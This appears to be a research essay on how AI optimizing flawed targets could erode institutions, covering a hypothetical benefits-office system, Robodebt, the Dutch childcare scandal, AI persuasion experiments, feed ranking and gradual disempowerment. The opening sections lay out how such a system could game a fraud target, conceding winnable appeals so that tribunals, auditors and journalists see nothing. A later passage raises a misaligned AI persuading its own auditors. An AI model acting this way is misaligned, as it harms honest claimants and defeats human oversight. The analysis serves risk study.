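Recorded fraud falls by 80 per cent. Three-quarters of the households that lose their money are honest, because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones, but the minister's target doesn't measure this. Still, an ordinary system's mistakes are easy to see, because it tends to misjudge the same kinds of people for the same reasons, and staff hear from them by phone.

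A far more capable system with control over letters, deadlines and legal correspondence could hit the target less visibly and without breaking a rule. The law lets the office ask for evidence, so the system could ask each household for the document it is least likely to have kept. It could choose which claims to stop partly by predicting who will give up, and write a legally adequate reason for every refusal. Where officials may record an overpayment as either fraud or error, it could record an error. The system could do all this without wishing to hurt anyone, as long as it predicts people's behavior well and its objective doesn't penalize it when an honest household gives up.

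Appeals would reveal little of this. Suppose a tenth of the 4,900 honest households appeal, and 400 of those 490 would win at a hearing. The office may concede any case before the hearing. If the system concedes those 400, the tribunal hears the other 90 and the office wins them all. The tribunal's records then show the office winning every case, and the 4,410 households that never appealed have no favorable ruling to cite. Claimants could use AI to write better appeals, but the newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that legal outcomes often depend on which side has the better case. If both sides improve, neither gains much, and here the office has the stronger system.

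An auditor who samples the files and checks each decision against the rules would find nothing wrong, since the harm lies in the pattern across files and in claims that people abandoned. Journalists usually find a scandal when many people tell them the same story, but these households would have letters giving different lawful reasons, and the press office could reply with accurate figures on fraud and appeals. Courts decide only the cases that claimants bring. If the office concedes a case, the judge usually has nothing left to rule on, and a challenge to the whole practice would require data that the office holds.

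This example gives the system a lot of authority and assumes that nobody looks beyond the office's own records. An independent body that visited 200 randomly chosen households whose claims had been stopped could expect to find that about 150 had claimed honestly. The visits would be cheap and would probably be enough to end the practice, but someone would have to propose and fund them at a time when every published figure showed success.

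### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two governments have run agencies that resembled the ordinary version of this office. In Australia, the scheme later known as Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, to compare the income that benefit recipients had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but when the agency lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual total evenly across the year.

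Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income during six months on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. The agency sent people like her a debt notice and left them to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government had counted on the scheme to save more than A$1 billion.

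The scheme ran from 2015 until November 2019, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled against averaged debts. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the agency did not appeal them or change its practice. The government later conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021, a judge of that court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

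The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued parents who received childcare benefits. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which claims staff should check, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Managers expected the campaign against fraud to pay for itself through recovered money, which gave officials a reason to recover as much as possible.

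Here, too, the checks failed for years. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Persistent parents and their lawyer, two members of parliament, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws eventually exposed the problem. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

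In the Dutch case, the model selected whom to check, officials made the fraud accusations, and a harsh reading of the law determined how much parents had to repay. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) overstates the model's role by citing the case as one in which AI falsely accused 30,000 parents of fraud.

Both cases show that a bad target can harm very large numbers of people for years in a rich democracy with courts, auditors and a free press. Neither state came close to collapse. Tax collection and elections continued, and both governments promised compensation. Outsiders could also understand what had gone wrong, since one worked example is enough to explain the averaging error. A superintelligent system's methods might be much harder to explain to a judge. In both cases people, rather than the software, concealed the failures. This suggests that an AI system's failure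 could stay hidden even if the system deceived no one, provided that officials had their own reasons to protect the figures.

### When AI works as intended

In an article published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue more broadly that AI damages civic institutions even when it is "working exactly as intended", as Hendrix (2026) puts it in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

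Hartzog and Silbey base this on what they call the affordances of AI, the uses that a technology's design encourages. AI encourages people to hand over skilled work. If the system does the work correctly, employees lose practice and newcomers never learn the skill. Otherwise, someone has to find and fix its mistakes. AI also hides decisions about values inside software. An insurer's filter might refuse a medical bill, for example, and the patient learns only that her costs have gone up. Finally, AI replaces contact between colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42 per cent of workers who had received useless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy.

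In law, they imagine a taxpayer billed $100,000 in back taxes by an AI system whose reasoning the tax office can't explain. Even if the amount is right, she can't contest the reasons or know whether a neighbour in the same position would get the same bill. They consider this an arbitrary use of state power. In universities, they expect AI to push work towards the average and steer researchers to questions with quantitative answers, while students lose faith in teachers who use AI to do their work. They worry that the volume of AI-generated text will make accurate reporting hard to find, and that newsrooms dependent on AI will lose the courage to publish what powerful people want to suppress.

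Hartzog and Silbey write that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas, which is hard to maintain now that an OpenAI model has refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. This doesn't weaken their points about reasons and responsibility, which don't depend on AI being bad at the work. Better systems may even make the problem worse by giving institutions a stronger reason to hand over decisions.

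Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026. His main objection, according to the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work, which he thinks makes AI look worse than it is. Many people with a legal problem have no lawyer, so for them the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. Perlman wants to examine particular uses of AI in institutions as they are, and he expects some of these uses to repair existing faults. He disclosed that Anthropic's Claude helped draft his text.

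The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, sees the dispute as being about how to handle risk. Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, whereas Hartzog and Silbey can be read as treating the loss of civic institutions as so grave and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Horwitz thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point, but it leads him to suggest that AI may be accelerating institutional decline rather than starting it, because public trust in institutions and respect for their rules were falling well before generative AI.

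Perlman's question is fair to ask of the benefits office. Human caseworkers also refuse honest claims, and the households affected would be better off with a system that refused fewer. But comparing error rates leaves out who would notice if the system got worse. An office that has let its caseworkers go may make fewer mistakes in a normal year but take much longer to notice when something goes wrong. Hartzog and Silbey are more persuasive about the loss of people who would notice than about their claim that destruction is certain. They support that claim with examples and theory, but with no measurements of institutions before and after they adopted AI.

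### How much governments already delegate

Governments have begun to hand some of this work to AI. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) reports that judges and legislators now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes. Hartzog and Silbey add examples from American agencies. The Food and Drug Administration moved parts of its approval process to a system named Elsa, which reportedly made up studies. The Department of Government Efficiency, set up under President Trump to cut spending, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. Algorithms also inform some decisions on bail and sentencing.

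These examples show that delegation has reached drafting, drug approval and criminal justice, but not how common it is. They also involve very different amounts of control. A published opinion would look the same whether the judge asked for a first draft and rewrote it, keeping the decision, or signed the draft after a quick read, giving most of the decision away. None of these reports describes anything close to the fourth step in Clarke's summary of Christiano, in which systems in law enforcement are "making all the decisions for us".

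Avery separates the practical problems of AI in law, such as accuracy and accountability, from what he calls the hard problem. Solutions to the practical problems are at least conceivable. The hard problem is whether a rule written by an AI system would deserve to count as law even if the system reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. If many citizens decided it didn't, some might stop feeling bound by it, and even a statute without errors could lose force.

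### Whether people could take the work back

None of this would matter much in the long run if people could reverse it. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Clarke argues that the main gap in Christiano's post is that it doesn't explain why society would be unable to change course. Clarke proposes several mechanisms, including dependence on the systems and the loss of human skills. After ten years of automated decisions, the benefits office might have nobody who could assess a claim by hand. Switching the system off would then stop payments to all 100,000 households, so a minister might reasonably prefer to leave a flawed system running.

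Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a similar process mathematically. Institutions treat human judgment as a slow and expensive step and remove it, and each removal leaves them less able to judge the next. In his simulations, human capacity declines until it can no longer recover after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These timescales depend on his assumptions, so they illustrate the mechanism but shouldn't be used as a forecast. He proposes deliberately protecting some inefficiency by guaranteeing budgets for long-term work and reserving certain decisions for human deliberation.

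The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that such a world would last. In the comments on Christiano's post, he argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. If they could no longer do that, he says, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman was replying to Christiano, who had just said his median expectation is that people will align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano had also conceded that the period he describes could look brief to an onlooker, with an AI takeover perhaps about a year after things go wrong.

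Christiano's measured-targets story is mainly about disempowerment. Collapse would also require the institutions to stop working. That might happen if the public learned that the figures had been misleading for years. Taxpayers who had trusted the benefits office could conclude that other offices were no better, and noncompliance could then spread as it does in Granovetter's model. But the Dutch public learned something close to this in 2020 and kept paying taxes.

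## Persuasion, trust and shared facts

The Dutch scandal ended with broad agreement about what the tax authority had done. Many institutions depend on such agreement. A trial settles a dispute only if both sides believe the documents are genuine. An election decides who governs only if most of the losing side believes the count. Measles keeps spreading unless about 95 per cent of people are immune, so a vaccination programme can fail even when nine in ten parents trust it. People also have to trust strangers, such as court clerks, vote counters and laboratory staff, whose work they can't check.

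An AI system could weaken this agreement without a political aim. A system that gains from engagement may show people whatever makes them angry, because angry people keep reading. One that gains from approval may tell people that they are right. In both cases the change in people's beliefs is a side effect, but a system that gains from compliance could change beliefs as a means to its goal. The benefits office's system, for instance, would save more money if claimants came to believe that appeals never succeed. AI systems could change beliefs through direct persuasion, the ranking of content, large volumes of machine-written text, or people's reliance on AI advisers and companions.

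### Direct persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

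The researchers also tested a system optimised for changing minds. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. The theorem on omitted attributes would suggest a similar result, because the proxy left out accuracy. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it persuaded people no better, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the source of the persuasion. A developer might therefore be able to avoid the loss of accuracy by rewarding it as well, without giving up much persuasiveness.

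*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, whereas political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, and about one respondent in ten changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, so the effect could be different in an ordinary campaign.

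Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Their advantage seems to come from volume, since a model replied with 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. How strongly they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated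 to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Institutions depend on what people do as well as on what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a chatbot for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. In Granovetter's terms, getting supporters to sign is like lowering their thresholds for acting. Someone who already resents a tax might need only a push to stop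 paying it, though refusing carries risks that signing a petition doesn't.

### Ranking by engagement

Most people encounter an AI system's choices more often in a social media feed than in a debate. Engagement-based ranking predicts which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and puts those first. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and compared the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them with the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Users said they valued the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization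 Algorithms at Scale* (2026) audited the same platform, now called X, and found 39 per cent more toxic content and 32 per cent more polarising content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

Ranking by what people say they want fixes only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues simulated this with the same tweets, anger fell. Hostility fell too, but almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets that attacked the user's own side, while keeping those that attacked the other side. A proxy can therefore describe each person's wishes more accurately and still leave out something that people need in common.

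It is harder to establish whether such feeds change people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts with several signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. For the last seven days, it moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero.

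*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole algorithm rather than one kind of post. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on hostility between parties. Switching it off changed neither. The algorithm also demoted posts by traditional news outlets and showed users conservative activists, whom some began to follow and kept following after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. It also suggests that restoring an old setting may not restore earlier opinions, which would make repair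 harder in link 4, the race between damage and repair.

Still, platforms may be able to reduce polarisation without losing their audience. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative algorithms that altered feeds on three platforms at once. They explain in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they assigned 9,386 people to one of these algorithms or to a control group for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. If that holds more widely, some of the damage occurs because nobody has looked for a better ranking rule.

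### Floods of machine-written text

Courts, regulators and scientific journals accept written submissions from strangers, and for most of their history the effort of writing kept the number down. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million under invented names. Language models could not yet give every comment its own argument and style. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often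 than the students' emails.

Suppose 1,000 people comment on a proposed rule and the regulator's staff can read 2,000 comments. If someone adds 99,000 machine-written comments, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 from real people. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the fakes and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the genuine comments leaves 990 fakes and 950 genuine ones, so more than half of what the staff read is still fake. The regulator could demand proof of identity, charge a fee or stop inviting comments. Each would help, but would also turn away some genuine commenters.

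An AI system told to win approval for a client's pipeline might produce such a flood, since extra comments cost almost nothing. But an agency can keep working despite a flood. The Commission still voted on its plan, and American agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them. The attorney general's findings and the legislators' replies show that floods can be very large and that officials often can't recognise machine-written text, but they don't measure how much worse officials' decisions become.

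### Advisers and companions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in ordinary use of an AI assistant by having Anthropic's Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values, which is a more personal idea than losing influence over society. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

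The researchers could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory the model had endorsed or regretting sending a message it had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures may be too low, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so.

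About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, against less than 1 per cent of those on software. Models most often distorted people's beliefs by agreeing with them, for instance by confirming their belief that colleagues or the government were persecuting them. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. That count may be too high, because when events are this rare, a small rate of false alarms could account for much of it. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

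The most important finding for a misspecified objective is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward the behaviour. A 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which people discussed personal conflicts with models, supports this. Those who got a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

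Most of these harms fall on individuals. They would damage institutions if many people's beliefs shifted in the same direction, or if enough people came to trust their assistant over any doctor, judge or newspaper that contradicted it. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that such cultural change goes unnoticed because it alters the preferences people would use to judge it. Sahoo offers no data for this, and some users in Sharma and colleagues' study did recognise what had happened to them.

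### AI that improves public reasoning

The same abilities can strengthen agreement on facts. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Many psychologists had considered such people almost unreachable. Costello and colleagues have since found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the model is instructed to argue.

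AI can also help people who disagree find common ground. In a 2024 study with more than 5,700 participants, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups write down their opinions on divisive British political questions. A model drafted a statement for the whole group, collected criticisms and revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The researchers had trained the model to write statements that group members would endorse, so optimising for approval did some good here. It helped that the statements had to win approval from everyone in the group, which flattering one side couldn't achieve, though a group can still agree on something false.

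Changes to feeds might also improve accuracy. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports an online experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues in which simple changes to the ranking rule led people to form more accurate and less polarised beliefs. All these systems did well because someone had chosen accuracy or agreement as a goal. Their success makes it more plausible that careful developers could protect shared facts, but it gives no reason to expect a system to protect them if its objective leaves them out.

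### Small and fading effects

Sceptics can point out that persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and the models' effect on charitable giving were no longer detectable. The researchers had paid people to take part, and few people will spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot outside a study. Rival campaigns can also use equally good models to push in opposite directions.

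These are good reasons to doubt that a single conversation could do lasting damage to an institution, but they are weaker when contact is constant. Suppose each conversation moves a person by s points, a share r of any shift survives until the next conversation, and the shifts add up. The total shift just after each conversation then levels off at s/(1 − r). If s is 10 and 40 per cent of a shift survives for a month, the total levels off at about 17 points with monthly conversations and about 49 with weekly ones. Daily conversations would produce a shift of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so at some stage further conversations must stop adding much. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research, and that effect matters more here than the effect of any single conversation.

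A small effect can also be enough where an institution has little margin. A shift of 2 percentage points would decide a close election, or take a vaccination rate from just above the level that stops measles to just below it, but it would make no difference to a court that nine in ten people trust. Rival campaigns may offset each other's influence, but one widely used assistant with a consistent slant would push all its users the same way, much like the consistent error in the welfare payments.

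### What a superintelligence would add

Some evidence suggests that human psychology limits how persuasive an AI can be. The 2025 experiments imply that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. The best ordinary chatbot in those experiments moved opinion by about 12 points. In 2026, much more capable models moved it by about 14, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different topics and control groups.

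The models' advantage also has a natural limit, because it seems to come from the number of checkable claims they make. Holding a model to human speed cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points. If tripling the number of claims again added another 4 points, the model would need to make more than 100 claims in a 14-minute conversation. Few people could take in that many, however intelligent the writer. Hackenburg and colleagues add that influential theories of communication predict hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, and that most people have little attention to spare for politics.

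Tailoring messages to individuals has not made them much more persuasive so far. It added 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in these tests knew very little about the participants. In the 2025 experiments, a model knew at most a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An AI companion that a woman had confided in every day for five years would know which friends she admires, what she is ashamed of and when she is tired. It would also be familiar to her, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that messages from people one already knows can be unusually effective. A superintelligence could combine this knowledge with control over what she reads and which people she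 meets online. It could also offer real favours, such as a job or a loan, which none of the experiments allowed.

The ceiling on persuasion is well supported for a single text conversation between strangers but has barely been tested in long relationships. It may also matter less than it appears, because the experiments measure how far a model can move an average person towards a chosen opinion, and an election can lose its authority without everyone adopting the same false belief about it. If one group of voters distrusts the voting machines, another the postal ballots and a third the judges, all three may reject the result without agreeing on why. Producing several incompatible doubts is probably easier than producing one shared conviction, because each person can be given the doubt they find most convincing.

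A superintelligence could also choose its audience. If a conversation succeeds with only one official in fifty, a system that can approach all fifty will usually find one, as long as the others don't tell each other about their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with a misaligned objective could use persuasion on the people who audit it. The remedies for a bad proxy depend on someone noticing the damage and deciding to change the objective. At an AI company, that decision might rest with a dozen people who talk to the system every day.

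## Economies and states that stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which fewer and fewer people's decisions matter, which would leave less reason to persuade officials. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems can't run without people, and that AI could end this dependence.

### The six claims

The argument has six steps:

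1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, that mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two kinds of control keep these systems in line. Explicit controls are deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
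4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case can't even keep themselves alive.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A mine owner who needs miners has to offer them something, and a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. The miners and soldiers have this influence whether or not they can vote. If machines did their jobs, they would lose it, and a constitution that protected everyone's vote would not replace it.

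Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can happen even while every AI system follows the goals its user gave it. Suppose every bank lets AI decide on loans, and each system does exactly what its bank asks. If automated companies are the safest borrowers, each bank makes better loans while less and less credit goes to businesses that employ people. Completely solving the problem of misspecified objectives would therefore not prevent this shift in lending.

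### Work and wages

People in rich countries get most of their money from work, and what they buy with it largely determines what companies make. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the American economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does the work, the money by default stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers need.

They expect competition to push companies to replace people with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but face few similar requirements for software. Expectations can also speed up the shift. If students think AI will soon do the accounts, fewer of them train as accountants, and companies that would have preferred a person then struggle to find one.

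Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the economic part of the argument a mathematical form. They divide all human work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

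Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (machines, for short), L is the amount of labour and A is productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. The formula applies until Φ reaches K/(K + L). Past that point, the tasks that only people can do no longer occupy everyone, so some people compete with machines at tasks both can do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

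Korinek and Suh start their simulations with K at 4.6, L at 1 and A at 0.5. If the number of machines stays fixed, these values give the following results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 99% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91% |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

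Wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human work more valuable. A lawyer whose software finds the precedents can take on more clients. Later, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left. By the time machines can do 82 per cent of tasks, the wage has fallen by almost two-thirds from its peak, even though the other tasks still need a person. Output has risen by 40 per cent over the same period.

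In the full model, owners also invest in more machines, which makes human work scarce again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment. If some tasks always remain for people, wages can grow forever with these parameters as long as the share of such tasks shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. When it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If this takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover from around the ninth year.

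Wages can collapse without making people poor. In the model, a single household owns all the machines, and its income grows by 18 per cent a year once automation is complete. In real countries, most people own little besides their home and perhaps a pension, so their standard of living would depend on whether the owners of the machines, or a state that taxed them, chose to share that income.

### Reasons to doubt full replacement

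The model includes some of the economists' doubts. If there is no limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines never automate all of them, and wages keep rising if enough of them are very hard. People may also choose to keep certain jobs for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could grow even after full automation became technically possible.

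Labour economists also point out that technology creates jobs. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI systems, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI systems existed. A machine with all the underlying abilities could do the new job from the first day.

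Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people could still find work, but it doesn't prevent their pay from falling. Under this principle, a country gains from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything. Similarly, because computing power is limited, it makes sense to use AI where its lead over people is greatest and leave other work to people. In the last row of the table, everyone has work, but at about a third of the peak wage. Scarce land and minerals make the problem worse. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such resources earn a tenth of output, wages peaked after about 10 years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even with slow automation.

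Other economists expect AI to spread slowly. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would profitably take over only about 5 per cent of the economy's tasks within ten years. He based this on studies of what models could do in 2023, so his estimate is a better guide to how slowly companies adopt a technology than to what current models can do.

These doubts are weaker if link 1 holds. With a superintelligence, the tasks that remained hard to automate would be mainly physical, and only until someone built good enough robots. Jobs that people choose to keep for humans would survive only while people had the power to insist on them. Implicit control also depends less on how many people have jobs than on which jobs they have. A few thousand judges, soldiers and tax inspectors who can refuse an order may restrain a government more than millions of café and care home workers.

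### Labour's share and employment in late 2026

American workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947, but most of the decline came before current AI. The share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

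A lower figure also circulated in December. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929. This figure isn't comparable with the first, which covers businesses outside farming and counts part of what self-employed people earn as labour income. The lower figure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, and counts only employees. Kulveit and colleagues use yet another measure when they say that labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so part of the apparent fall from 60 to 49.6 per cent comes from the change of measure.

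The job market shows little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Among graduates aged 25 and over, whose jobs AI might threaten first, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent. Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, and Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) notes that the labour force shrank by about 1 million over the year. But the share of all adults in work fell only slightly, from 59.6 to 59.3 per cent. Slow hiring also has an explanation unrelated to AI. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with net immigration near zero, an average of 47,000 new jobs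 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

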